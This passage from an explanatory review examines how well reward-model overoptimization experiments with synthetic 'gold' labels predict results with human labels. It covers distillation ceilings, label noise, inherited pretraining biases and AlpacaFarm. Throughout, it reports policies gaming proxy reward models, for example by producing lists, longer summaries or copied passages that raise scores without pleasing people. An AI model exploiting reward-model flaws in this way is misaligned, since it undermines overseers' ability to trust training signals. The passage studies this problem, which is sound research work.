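The first design, which RewardBench uses for math, predicted almost nothing. Human-written solutions were about half as long as GPT-4o's step-by-step solutions, so a reward model's preference for long or short answers could decide its test score. Rewriting the correct solutions and drawing the wrong ones from several models removed much of this difference. In the last two designs, a reward model also had to score every correct solution above every wrong one to pass, which makes passing by luck less likely.

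These high figures don't show that the same tests would identify the best reward model for reinforcement learning. One design had an R² of nearly 0.9 with overoptimization but only 0.74 with the performance of policies trained by PPO, while another had an R² above 0.83 with PPO performance. Kim and colleagues take this as a case of Goodhart's law, in which a test tuned too closely to one measure gets worse at predicting another. Their evidence is weak because, with 14 reward models, a 95% confidence interval around an R² of 0.74 runs from about 0.37 to 0.91, which includes 0.83.

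## What happens as the proxy nears the gold model in capacity?

Training a proxy on a gold model's labels is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs. The proxy can at most agree with the gold model on every label. This limit is the distillation ceiling, and it restricts both what a proxy can achieve and what the experiment can show about people. Near the ceiling, a better result may mean only that the proxy has copied the gold model more completely.

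### The most a proxy can gain

When the labels follow the gold model's ranking exactly, the gold model gets every held-out comparison right by definition, so a proxy can at best equal it. Under best-of-n, choosing by a proxy's score also can't give a higher average gold score than choosing by gold score, which always picks the highest-scoring of the n responses.

The model of independent, normally distributed noise gives a rough idea of how much room is left below this ceiling. In that model, a proxy with accuracy a achieves a fraction

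sin(π(a - 1/2))

of the gain that best-of-n would get from the gold model itself. The fraction is the correlation between the proxy's scores and the gold scores, and it doesn't depend on n. It is 0.59 at 70% accuracy, 0.86 at 83%, and 0.95 at 90%. With best-of-1,000, the gold model would raise the average gold score by about 3.2 standard deviations, and a proxy with 83% accuracy would raise it by about 2.8.

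If errors were this harmless, a proxy would get most of the available gain long before it became a close copy of the gold model. Trained proxies make more harmful errors, so moving closer to the gold model probably helps mostly by avoiding the fall in gold scores.

The highest accuracy a proxy can expect is lower when researchers draw the labels at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. In the noisy dataset of Aouad and colleagues, 33.6% of the labels contradicted the gold model's ranking, so no proxy could expect to predict more than 66.4% of them correctly. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) also drew its labels this way, using gold models with 13 billion parameters and proxies with 7 billion. The proxies' validation accuracy was 69% on conversations and 76% on summaries. If the validation labels were also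 drawn at random, proxies with these accuracies could have matched their gold models almost completely.

### An exact copy never overoptimizes

If a proxy gave every response the same score as the gold model, any policy that raised the proxy score would raise the gold score by the same amount, however far the policy moved from its starting point. The gold score would never peak and then fall while the proxy score kept rising.

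This affects how to interpret the fall in β (the coefficient behind the decline in gold scores) as proxies grow. Gao and colleagues read it as a sign that larger reward models are more robust. Some of the fall may instead occur because a larger network can reproduce more of one particular gold model, including its mistakes. This is an inference from the design, and none of the experiments described so far has tested it.

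Gao and colleagues' gold model was a GPT-3 network with 6 billion parameters, so a proxy of the same size and design could in principle have the same weights and make no errors. There is no guarantee that a reward model of any given size can represent human preferences. As proxies grow, their errors could therefore shrink toward zero with gold labels but level off well above zero with human labels. A trend measured with gold labels would then overstate the benefits of size.

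The trend offers some evidence against copying as the main cause. β changed smoothly over a thousandfold range of proxy sizes, and most of those proxies were far smaller than the gold model. A 30-million-parameter proxy, for example, is one two-hundredth the size of the gold model. If β depended on closeness in size, it should have dropped faster among the largest proxies, but Gao and colleagues report no such bend. The smooth trend doesn't rule out copying, though, because a proxy can reproduce more and more of the gold model's behavior well before it matches the gold model in size.

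Researchers could test this inference by training gold models with 2, 8 and 32 billion parameters on the same human comparisons, then training 1-billion-parameter proxies on each one's labels. If β depended only on the proxy's size, it would be about the same in all three cases. If it also depended on how easily the proxy can copy the gold model, it would probably be lowest for the smallest gold model, which should be the easiest to copy.

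Another test would score the same optimized policies with a second judge, from a different model family and trained on different people's choices. This judge should also prefer the policies optimized against larger proxies if those proxies had learned more about what makes a response good, but not if they had only learned more of the gold model's quirks.

Raychev and colleagues ran a small check of this second kind, but it compared direct and reasoning proxies of the same size, not proxies of different sizes. They took each policy at its peak gold rating and had a much larger Qwen3 model (235 billion parameters) choose between the policies' stories.

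| Proxy size (billions of parameters) | Direct proxy's policy preferred, implied by gold ratings | Direct proxy's policy preferred by the second judge | 95% interval for the second judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 69% | 17 of 40 (42.5%) | 28.5% to 57.8% |
| 14 | 82% | 25 of 40 (62.5%) | 47.0% to 75.8% |

In both cases, the direct proxy's policy did worse with the second judge than its gold rating implied. That fits the suspicion that the gold model was biased toward direct proxies, but the evidence is weak. The gold ratings also have wide intervals, and picking each policy at its peak gold rating tends to select moments when that rating was too high.

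### How close experiments have come

Researchers have generally kept the gold model's capacity well above the proxy's on purpose. Coste and colleagues justified their 7-billion-parameter gold model partly on the grounds that it was "significantly larger" than any of their proxies. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues went further in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) and changed their gold model partway through.

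Ono and colleagues trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, using a proxy the same size as each policy. For policies and proxies with 1 or 1.5 billion parameters, the gold model was Skywork-Reward, an open reward model with 8 billion parameters. For those with 2.8 or 3 billion, the researchers switched to GPT-4.1 Nano, an OpenAI model of undisclosed size, because they required a gold model more capable than the proxy. Skywork-Reward would still have been 2.7 times as large as the 3-billion-parameter proxy, a wider margin than Gao and colleagues had.

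The table shows the largest proxy in each experiment that varied proxy size.

| Experiment | Gold model (billions of parameters) | Largest proxy (billions of parameters) | Proxy size divided by gold size | Model families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | Same |
| Raychev and colleagues | 32 | 14 | 0.44 | Same |
| Ono and colleagues, first gold model | 8 | 1.5 | 0.19 | Different |
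| Ono and colleagues, second gold model | Undisclosed | 3 | Unknown | Different |
| Coste and colleagues | 7 | 1.3 | 0.19 | Different |
| Aouad and colleagues | 70 | 4 | 0.06 | Different |

In every sweep with a known gold size, even the largest proxy is smaller than the gold model. The 7-billion-parameter proxies trained on 13-billion-parameter gold models come slightly closer, with a ratio of 0.54, but that study used only one proxy size. *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (2024) used proxies based on Gemma 2B and Mistral 7B, and the larger one may have been as big as its gold model. But the two proxies come from different model families, so the study can't isolate the effect of size.

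Wen and colleagues tested ten reward models of equal size, using each in turn as the gold model, and gold scores still fell in many of the proxy-gold pairs. The proxies hadn't been trained on the gold model's labels, so matching its capacity doesn't protect against overoptimization unless the proxy also reproduces its judgments.

Parameter counts are also only a rough measure of capacity. Liu and colleagues' gold model, gpt-oss-120b, activates about 5 billion of its parameters for each token. By active parameters, their 14-billion-parameter proxy was larger than the gold model, and it still led to severe overoptimization.

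The gold model can be smaller than the proxy, because its scores are correct by definition within the experiment. A more capable gold model keeps the proxy imperfect, as a reward model trained on human labels would be. But a researcher who always uses a much more capable gold model can't observe what happens as the proxy nears the gold model in capacity.

Changing the gold model partway through also makes the results hard to compare across sizes. With a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, the share of summaries preferred to human-written ones rose from 66.9% with 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen models to 89.9% with 3-billion-parameter ones, but the policy, the proxy and the judge all changed. To see how much the judge mattered, Ono and colleagues had other models score the policies they had trained with 1-billion-parameter proxies.

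| Judge | Standard training | Ono and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, 8B (the original gold model) | 21.0% | 60.0% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 28.6% | 78.5% |
| Gemma 3, 27B | 13.3% | 43.7% |

The same policy's win rate varied by up to 35 percentage points across three judges. All three agreed on which training method was better, which suggests that comparisons between methods carry over to new judges more easily than win rates do.

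A fuller sweep could follow the design of *Scaling Properties of Same-Family On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which trained Qwen2.5 policies with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on math problems with guidance from a teacher model. Its 25 student-teacher pairs include students smaller than their teacher, the same size, and larger. It follows Gao and colleagues in comparing a proxy with a gold score, but the teacher supplies the proxy reward and the gold score is accuracy on held-out problems. The same kind of grid, with gold reward models as the teachers and proxies as the students, would cover the sizes that existing experiments leave out.

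### How closely models copy in practice

The ceiling would distort the results most if proxies came near it, but the available measurements suggest that they usually don't. Raychev and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter reasoning proxy, trained on the gold model's labels, matched the gold model on 83.2% of held-out story pairs. Taking the majority of 5 or 16 sampled verdicts improved the trained reasoning proxies only modestly, so most of their remaining disagreement with the gold model isn't due to sampling randomness.

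The researchers also trained the 4-billion-parameter model to imitate reasoning written by the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, which was the starting point for the gold model. This raised agreement with the gold model only from 60.0% to 64.7%, a smaller gain than training on the gold model's own verdicts produced.

Agreement is lower still on the responses that matter most for overoptimization, which are those the policy currently produces. Ono and colleagues measured how often a 1-billion-parameter proxy and the gold model ranked pairs of these responses in the same order. Under standard training, agreement fell toward 50%, the level of random guessing, as the policy moved away from its starting point.

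Their own method, which builds on a variant of GRPO, aims to slow this drift. If a small change in the proxy would move a response's score across the average for its prompt, the method reduces that response's influence on training and can even reverse it. With this method, agreement stayed at around 60%, which is better than guessing but far from full agreement.

More labels didn't reliably close the gap either. Ono and colleagues increased the number of comparisons from 116,000 to 2.3 million by generating more pairs for the same prompts. Beyond about a million comparisons, the proxy overfitted its training data and the policies got worse.

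Research on distillation in other settings gives further reason to doubt that equal capacity would produce an exact copy. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) found that student networks often gave noticeably different predictions from their teachers, even when the students had enough capacity to match them perfectly. They identified the difficulty of optimization as a key reason. This is relevant to reward models because it shows that training may not find a function even when the network can represent it. But they worked mainly with image classifiers, and reward models start from pretrained language models, which may make copying easier.

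Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Scaling Laws* that a stronger teacher helps a distilled language model predict text only up to a point, beyond which it can make the student worse. This effect is known as the capacity gap. If reward models behave the same way, a proxy might copy a 70-billion-parameter gold model less well than it copies a smaller one. The parallel is loose because the distilled students learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, while a proxy in gold-label experiments usually learns only which of two responses the gold model prefers.

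Researchers can give a proxy more information than a choice between responses. *RM-Distiller* (2026) trains a 3-billion-parameter reward model with GPT-4o or a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the teacher. Some of the methods it compares use how strongly the teacher prefers a response, the teacher's written critiques, or its revisions of a response. A gold-and-proxy experiment could test how much of the remaining error comes from the limited information in each label by training proxies on gold scores as well as choices.

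There is also evidence of a limit on the student's side. *Solving Without Stopping* (2026) distilled small reasoning models and found that they performed worse than their teacher, with the smallest falling furthest behind. After distillation, no model's success rate on a single attempt exceeded the share of problems it had solved at least once in many attempts before distillation. Part of the shortfall came from some small students not finishing their answers, which could also happen to a proxy that writes out its reasoning but not to one that outputs only a score.

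### What a copy is worth to people

Even a proxy that copied the gold model exactly would agree with people only as often as the gold model does. The gold model of Raychev and colleagues matches the Reddit votes 79% of the time. The 4-billion-parameter proxy isn't an exact copy, and the published figures aren't enough to determine how often it agrees with the votes.

Each pair has only two possible verdicts, so the proxy agrees with the votes in two situations. Either it follows the gold model when the gold model is right, or it departs from the gold model when the gold model is wrong. (Here "right" just means in agreement with the votes.) If the proxy's departures are independent of the gold model's errors, its agreement with the votes is

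0.79 × 0.832 + 0.21 × 0.168 ≈ 0.69.

Without the assumption of independence, the proxy could agree with people anywhere from 62% to 96% of the time. At the low end, the proxy departs from the gold model only when the gold model is right, so the errors add up to 21% + 16.8% = 37.8%. At the high end, every departure corrects one of the gold model's errors, which leaves 21% - 16.8% = 4.2%. The proxy can therefore agree with people more often than the gold model does.

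The proxy agrees with human preferences more often than the gold model does whenever more than half of its departures from the gold model are corrections. If those departures were independent of the gold model's errors, only 21% would be corrections, because the gold model is wrong 21% of the time.

Both models probably make more mistakes on difficult pairs, which would change the estimate. Suppose half the pairs are easy, and on these the gold model agrees with the votes 95% of the time and the proxy agrees with the gold model 97% of the time. To keep the published averages, the figures for the other half must be 63% and 69.4%. If the proxy's disagreements with the gold model are independent of the gold model's errors within each half, the proxy agrees with the votes on about 74% of all pairs. That is higher than the 69% estimate but still below the gold model's 79%. Shared difficulty alone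 can't make the proxy more accurate than the gold model as long as the gold model is right more than half the time on every kind of pair. The proxy would have to disagree with the gold model specifically on pairs the gold model gets wrong.

This could happen if the gold model's errors were erratic. A gold model trained on noisy votes may have picked up errors that follow no clear pattern, and a proxy that learned only the general pattern of the gold labels would not reproduce them. Errors with a simple pattern, such as scoring longer stories too highly, are easy to learn, so the proxy would probably reproduce those.

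The two percentages may cover slightly different subsets of the 1,000 held-out story pairs. The researchers dropped pairs from the proxies' training data when the gold model gave no usable verdict, and they may have done the same here. If they dropped 50 pairs on which the gold model did no better than chance, its agreement with the votes on the rest would be 80.5%, and the independent estimate would rise only from 69% to 70%. Researchers who have the proxy's verdicts could compare them with the votes directly instead of estimating the agreement.

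The same arithmetic shows how improvements measured against the gold model translate into agreement with people. Let g be the gold model's agreement with people and a the proxy's agreement with the gold model. If errors are independent, the proxy's agreement with people is

(1 - g) + (2g - 1)a.

With g = 0.79, each percentage point of agreement with the gold model adds only 0.58 points of agreement with the votes. Raising agreement with the gold model from 83.2% to 100%, a gain of 16.8 points, would therefore add about 10 points of agreement with the votes. If the gold model agreed with people 60% of the time, each point would add only 0.2. A synthetic experiment can therefore overstate how much a larger proxy improves agreement with people, even when the direction of the trend is right.

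*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) studied proxies larger than the models that labeled their training data. The researchers trained small models on the correct labels for a task, used them to label new data, and trained larger models on those labels. One of the tasks was reward modeling, with human comparisons from ChatGPT's development. The small model supplied the labels, as a gold model would, but the researchers scored the larger model against people's choices.

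On the reward modeling task, a large model trained on a small model's labels usually closed about 10% of the gap between the small model's accuracy and the accuracy the large model could reach with human labels. It rarely closed more than 20%. If the small model had an accuracy of 65% and the large model could reach 75% with human labels, closing 10% of the gap would give 66%. In that example, only slightly more than half of the large model's disagreements with the small model would be corrections.

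The result from Burns and colleagues is the closest evidence on what would happen if a proxy were larger than its gold model, and it suggests that people would benefit little from the extra size. But they measured accuracy on held-out comparisons, so their result doesn't show whether a larger proxy would hold up better when a policy is optimized against it.

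## How do gold labels differ from human labels?

Most of the differences between a gold model's labels and people's labels make the gold labels easier to learn, so synthetic experiments should tend to make proxies look better than they would with human labels. A few differences have the opposite effect.

### One scorer, many labelers

A gold model that outputs a score always gives the same label when a comparison is repeated, but people are less consistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of people's preferences about how language models use memory, ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same response both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. When they had first called one response only slightly better, they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%).

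These figures imply a limit on how accurately any reward model could predict such labels. Suppose a person labels the same pair twice, each time independently picking their usual favorite with probability q. The two choices match with probability q² + (1 - q)². If q is the same for every pair, a 68% match rate gives q = 0.8, so even a perfect model of the person's tastes would predict only 80% of their choices. The limit is lower if q varies between pairs, falling to 68% if the person is certain about 36% of the pairs and guesses on the rest. For deterministic gold labels, the limit is 100%.

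*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) compares human votes with a language model's verdicts on the same pairs of chatbot answers. The prompts and votes come from LMArena. The model matched the voter's label 68% of the time. Some of the disagreement comes from inconsistent voters and some from the model's errors, but the overall rate doesn't separate the two. Some bad labels are also deliberate or automated, and Aouad and colleagues obtained 10,000 further examples that LMArena had flagged as bot or adversarial activity.

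How much people disagree with each other depends on the task. In *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), three raters judged each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia-care conversations. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is chance level and 1 is complete agreement. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people comparing the persuasiveness of two arguments agreed 56% of the time. The labelers who compared Reddit summaries for Stiennon and colleagues agreed 72% of the time.

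A model can still be a reasonable stand-in for the majority. In the persuasiveness study, a language model matched the majority's choice 72% of the time, while on average only 65% of the people judging a pair were in the majority. In the dementia-care study, a language model matched the majority 81% of the time.

When researchers use the Bradley-Terry formula to add noise to gold labels, most of the mistakes fall on pairs with similar gold scores. Human disagreement may not follow a model's scores so closely. *STATe-of-Thoughts* groups pairs of arguments by how far apart a language model had rated them. People agreed with each other on 58% of the pairs with a small gap, 52% with a medium gap and 58% with a large gap. If people disagree as often on pairs with a large gap in gold scores as on pairs with a small one, Bradley-Terry noise adds too few mistakes to the large-gap pairs to match human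 labels.

By contrast, in a small study of grammar correction, people and models tended to find the same pairs difficult. In *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), four people judged 50 pairs on which three language models had agreed and 50 on which the models had split. The people reached a consensus on 62% of the first group and 38% of the second.

Because gold labels are consistent, a proxy should learn more from each gold comparison than from a human one, so synthetic curves probably overstate the gain from a given number of human labels. But deterministic gold labels don't show how close two responses are, as human disagreement does, which reduces this advantage.

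### Preferences that no single score can represent

Random inconsistency averages out over many labels, but some human disagreement doesn't. Suppose three people rank an accurate answer, a short answer and a friendly answer as follows.

| Reader | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Accurate | Short | Friendly |
| Ben | Short | Friendly | Accurate |
| Cara | Friendly | Accurate | Short |

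Two of the three people prefer the accurate answer to the short one, two prefer the short one to the friendly one, and two prefer the friendly one to the accurate one. Each person's preferences are consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle, because each answer would have to score higher than the next, and the last higher than the first.

If all three people label every pair, the Bradley-Terry model fits best when it gives the three answers equal scores. It predicts a 50% chance for each answer in a pair, although two-thirds of the labels favor one of them. Its average loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for a model that predicts the true shares. Neither more labels nor a larger reward model would close this gap, as long as the model gives each answer a single score.

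Pooling labels from groups with opposed tastes causes a different problem. Suppose 60% of labelers score long answers 2 points above short ones, and the other 40% score short answers 2 points above long ones. By the Bradley-Terry formula, each labeler picks their preferred kind 88% of the time, so 58% of all labels favor the long answer. A reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores long answers only about 0.3 points higher, as if labelers hardly cared about length, although they all have strong preferences. A policy optimized against this model would write longer answers, which 40% of people would like less.

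A scalar gold model (one that gives each response a single score) can't produce either pattern. A proxy that also outputs a single score could in principle fit the gold model's labels perfectly, so making the proxy larger and adding data can keep helping for longer than with human labels. This bias should be largest where people's tastes differ most and small where they largely agree.

The theory of Aouad and colleagues also assumes that the random errors in different labels are independent, given the gold scores. Human labels, however, come in batches from the same people. If ten people with different feelings about length each label 100 pairs, the 1,000 labels reflect the tastes of only ten people. Collecting another 1,000 labels from the same people wouldn't make the group more representative.

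The gold model of Raychev and colleagues is a partial exception because it reads two stories together and picks one. Its preferences could therefore form cycles, and its choice could depend on which story comes first. But they dropped pairs from the proxies' training data when the gold model's choices in the two orders cancelled out, which probably removed many of the hardest cases. They also compared policies using Elo ratings, which put every policy on a single scale and so can't show cycles.

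Experiments with gold labels can't show how often real preferences form cycles or split into groups. Researchers could measure this by having the same people compare every pair in sets of three responses and repeat some comparisons later. If people agreed with themselves much more often than with each other, differences in taste would explain much of the disagreement.

### Shared pretraining and shared mistakes

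A reward model's pretraining can affect how it scores responses unlike those in its training comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured this effect using human preference data. They pretrained five versions of T5, an open language model, at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which determined the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then trained each version five times as a reward model on the same comparisons, giving 25 reward models per size.

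The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. Differences appeared under best-of-n, when one reward model picked the best of 64 summaries and the others scored its choice. The table shows how much the average score rose compared with a single random summary.

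| Reward model size (parameters) | Scored by the model that chose | Scored by models from the same pretraining run | Scored by models from other pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| 770 million | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| 3 billion | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |

Each model scored its own choices too high, and other models from the same pretraining run made much of the same error. Scoring those choices with a model from the same run exposed only about a quarter to a half as much of the exaggeration as using a model from a different run. When choosing among 16 summaries, two of the largest models picked the same one 57% of the time if they shared a pretraining run and 40% if they didn't.

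A gold model that shares pretraining with its proxies should therefore miss some of their mistakes, so the measured gap between proxy and gold scores will be too small. Gao and colleagues used GPT-3 models throughout, and Raychev and colleagues used Qwen3 models. But reward models of different sizes in one family don't start from the same weights, so they may be more like the models in the table's last column, which still shared an architecture and a source of text. The table doesn't measure how much more two unrelated families would disagree.

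Eisenstein and colleagues also evaluated their optimized policies with two larger models. One was a T5 reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the reward models used for optimization. The other was PaLM 2, a Google model that wasn't trained on those comparisons and evaluated responses using written instructions. Evaluation with PaLM 2 showed more overoptimization during reinforcement learning than evaluation with the T5 model. A gold model is tied even more closely to its proxies than the T5 model was, because it provides their training labels.

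Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, identified some of the preferences that reward models inherit. They had ten leading open reward models, each based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to questions about the greatest or worst thing ever. For the greatest thing, Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "love", higher.

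A language model has such leanings before anyone trains it on comparisons. In the idealized form of reinforcement learning described earlier, the reward determines how the policy's probabilities change, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities acts as a reward that would turn one into the other. Christian and colleagues used a version of this ratio weighted toward likely words to compare Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models of various sizes. "Freedom" scored above "Love" for Llama relative to Gemma in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. Large gold models may therefore have especially strong leanings.

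Training on preference data weakens these leanings only slowly. Christian and colleagues trained Llama and Gemma reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two narrowed early in training but never closed. It shrank substantially only with about 100,000 comparisons or more, and reward models based on Qwen still differed from both at that point. The tests covered one-word answers and a few kinds of values, so the effect on full responses may differ.

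Gao and colleagues trained their proxies on 90,000 comparisons labeled by a gold model from the same family, so the proxies probably had fewer inherited preferences to unlearn than they would have had with human labels. Aouad and colleagues used a Llama-based gold model and Qwen3 proxies, so their proxies may have had to learn the gold model's inherited preferences from its labels. That would make the gold labels harder to learn and, in this respect, more like human labels. Neither experiment varied the model family, so the size of the effect is unknown.

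Different language models can also agree with each other more than people do. In *TaP* (2025), language models agreed on more than 90% of comparisons, well above the rate for human annotators. They may have judged more accurately or made the same mistakes. Agreement between language models was lower in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), at 78% on average, so replacing one gold model with another could change about one label in five.

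### An inconclusive second opinion

Raychev and colleagues suggest that their gold model could have favored the direct proxies because it and the proxies had similar starting points. On unfamiliar stories, a trained judge may fall back on the preferences of the model it started from. The researchers propose comparing the gold model with its untrained version on human-written stories and on the policies' stories, but they haven't done this.

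In the small follow-up audit described earlier, the stories appeared in random order and the second judge was told not to favor length. In 42 of 80 comparisons across both proxy sizes, the judge preferred the output that the gold model favored (52.5%, 95% interval 41.7% to 63.1%). Because the interval includes 50%, we can't tell from the audit which kind of policy wrote better stories.

Averaged over the two proxy sizes, the gold ratings implied a win rate of about 75%, which is above the audit's entire interval. But the lower ends of the gold ratings' own intervals imply about 62%, which the audit can't rule out. A judge with the same preferences as the gold model but more random errors would also give a result closer to 50%. Because the second judge is another Qwen3 model, it may share some of the gold model's mistakes. An audit with human readers, or with a judge from another model family,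 would be more informative.

### When a higher gold score means a worse answer

A proxy can learn a gold model's mistakes, such as overrating length, and a policy can then exploit them. Eisenstein and colleagues found errors that all five reward models in an ensemble shared, even though each came from a different pretraining run. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers were in list form, compared with only about 8% of responses in the human comparisons. The reward models favored lists even though people had preferred and rejected them about equally often.

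The summarization policies also began writing summaries that were twice as long and copied longer passages from the original post, although the summaries people preferred had been only slightly longer than those they rejected. Another policy, trained to write factually accurate summaries, wrote shorter ones and left out numbers. Averaging the ensemble's scores didn't prevent these changes, because all five models gave higher scores to the same changes.

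If one of these reward models had been the gold model and another the proxy, the gold score would probably have risen as the lists became more common. Errors that the proxy and gold models share make synthetic experiments understate overoptimization, and can make gold scores peak later than human approval would.

The two studies of ensembles fit this account. Using gold labels, Coste and colleagues found that combining five proxies cautiously removed the decline in gold score under best-of-n. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and found that ensembles reduced overoptimization but didn't eliminate it. They described their conclusions as more negative. The studies also used different models and optimization settings, so the source of the labels may not explain the difference.

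Gao and colleagues considered the untested mismatch between the labels and what people intend to be their study's main limitation, and the correlation between reward models a lesser one. The mismatch includes answers that only appear correct, as well as harder philosophical problems. They cite Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018), who argued that favoring simple explanations isn't enough to infer what an irrational agent wants.

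Human judges may not detect this mismatch either. Suppose labelers prefer a confident summary because they miss a false claim in it. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to favor confident claims, and the same labelers may then approve of the optimized policy's summaries. Testing for this requires better judgments than the original labels, such as those of people who have more time or can check the facts. Gao and colleagues suggest that recursive reward modeling, in which AI systems help people evaluate other systems, could possibly reduce the mismatch, but they note that it has theoretical limitations.

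## Do the trends hold when people give the labels?

In a full test, people would label the comparisons that train the reward model and judge the responses of the policies optimized against it. Researchers have done this for some policies, but most studies with human labels only measure a reward model's accuracy on held-out human labels or have a second reward model judge the policy. The table compares four findings from synthetic labels with each kind of evidence.

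| Finding with gold labels | Human labels, with accuracy or a second model as the measure | Human labels, with people judging the optimized policy |
|---|---|---|
| Larger proxies do better | Supported | Mixed, with no controlled test |
| More labels help, with diminishing returns | Supported | Missing |
| Quality rises, then falls under optimization | Supported | Supported |
| Larger proxies delay the fall | Supported in one study | Missing |

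### People see the rise and fall too

The human evidence is strongest for overoptimization. In the clearest case, described earlier, labelers' approval of summaries rose and then fell as Stiennon and colleagues optimized their policies more heavily with PPO. One policy had moved about 250 nats from its starting point, roughly 25 times the distance at which OpenAI puts the usual turning point.

Because people both labeled the training comparisons and judged the results, the curve measures the whole difference between the reward model's score and human approval, of which a gold model can measure only part. But the curve covers only one task and one reward model, an earlier version of the ones the team finally used. It shows that human approval can peak and then fall, but not whether approval follows the formulas that Gao and colleagues fitted to gold scores.

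The reward models also became less reliable on the kind of text that optimization produces. On pairs of summaries from policies trained with human feedback, they matched labelers' choices 62% of the time. ROUGE, a standard measure of word overlap with a reference summary, matched labelers' choices about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised models and about 50% of the time, the rate expected from guessing, on those from the optimized policy.

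### One pipeline, three sources of labels

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) ran the same pipeline with human labels, simulated labels that imitate human inconsistency, and plain GPT-4 labels. Their starting policy was a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model fine-tuned on 10,000 example answers. This model wrote pairs of responses to another 10,000 instructions, and these pairs became the training comparisons.

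For the human labels, the researchers tested 34 crowdworkers and selected 16 who agreed with the researchers' choices more than 70% of the time. Labeling the 10,000 pairs cost $3,000.

The simulated labels came from a pool of 13 annotators, each a different prompt to GPT-4, ChatGPT or Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The prompts varied in format and in the examples they included, and two told the model to prefer long or short answers. The researchers then added noise by replacing half the labels with coin tosses, which flipped a quarter of all labels on average. The plain GPT-4 labels came from a single prompt, with sampling randomness turned off.

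The researchers scored each policy by its win rate, the share of 805 test instructions on which the judge preferred its response to Davinci003's. People judged the policies trained on human labels, and a model judged those trained on synthetic labels.

| | Human labels | Simulated labels with added variability | Plain GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of training labels | Crowdworkers | 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels flipped | One GPT-4 prompt |
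| Judge of the policies | Crowdworkers | The 13 simulated annotators, without flips | GPT-4 |
| Variability of training labels | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Win rate rises, then falls | Yes | Yes | No |

Variability here is how often one label differs from the majority of three others for the same pair.

Dubois and colleagues optimized policies with PPO, best-of-n and expert iteration, which fine-tunes the policy on its own best-of-n responses. With human labels and with noisy simulated labels, win rates rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. PPO performed best after 40 to 80 of its 390 steps, and best-of-n performed best at around n = 16, or a KL divergence of 1.8 nats. With plain GPT-4 labels, win rates didn't fall.

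The fall under best-of-n may be small. The published human win rates are 51% for best-of-16 and 50.7% for best-of-1,024, compared with 44% for the starting policy, and each has a standard error of nearly two points. (The two figures could also be a single result with inconsistent values of n.)

The researchers attribute the decline to inconsistent labels, which they say produce a worse reward model that a policy can then exploit. They write that a consistent labeler is "very easy" for a reward model to emulate. They tested this with best-of-n by adding and removing the two sources of variability, random label flips and the pool of 13. Without flips, neither the single GPT-4 prompt nor the pool led to a decline. Flips alone seemed to be enough to cause one, and flips combined with the pool gave the strongest decline.

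This supports their explanation for simulated labels, but the simulated arm doesn't independently confirm the human result, because the researchers adjusted the simulator until it reproduced the effect. They tried flip rates of 0, 17.5, 25 and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that caused overoptimization.

The amount of variability probably doesn't fully explain the human result either. If each label from the unflipped pool matches the pool's usual choice with probability 0.8, it differs from the majority of three others 26% of the time, the published figure for the pool. Flipping a quarter of the labels raises this to 43%, which also matches the published figure. Flipping 17.5% would give about 39%, more than the 35% for people. Yet flipping 17.5% didn't cause overoptimization, at least under best-of-n with simulated judges. Something else about human labels may have added to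 the effect, such as mistakes that follow a pattern a reward model can learn.

### When the simulated judge and people disagree

Dubois and colleagues also had people judge policies trained on simulated labels, which allows a rare direct comparison of a synthetic judge with human readers.

| Policy | Win rate with people as judges |
|---|---|
| Starting policy | 44% |
| PPO, noisy simulated labels | 43% |
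| PPO, plain GPT-4 labels | 50% |
| PPO, human labels | 55% |

PPO with noisy simulated labels raised the win rate from 36.7% to 46.8% according to simulated judges, which would have looked like a clear success without human evaluation. Human judges found no improvement. Given the standard errors, a true gain of four points in the human win rate is possible, but a gain of ten is very unlikely.

The simulator was better at ranking training methods. When the researchers ranked systems by simulated and by human win rate, the rank correlation was 0.98, or 0.94 among only the models they had trained themselves. For both figures, the human ranking used policies trained on human labels. A synthetic experiment can therefore help a developer choose a method even if the resulting policy is no better for people. It is less useful for choosing settings, since the best KL penalty for PPO was ten times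 as strong with human labels as with simulated ones.

### Exact labels and the missing decline

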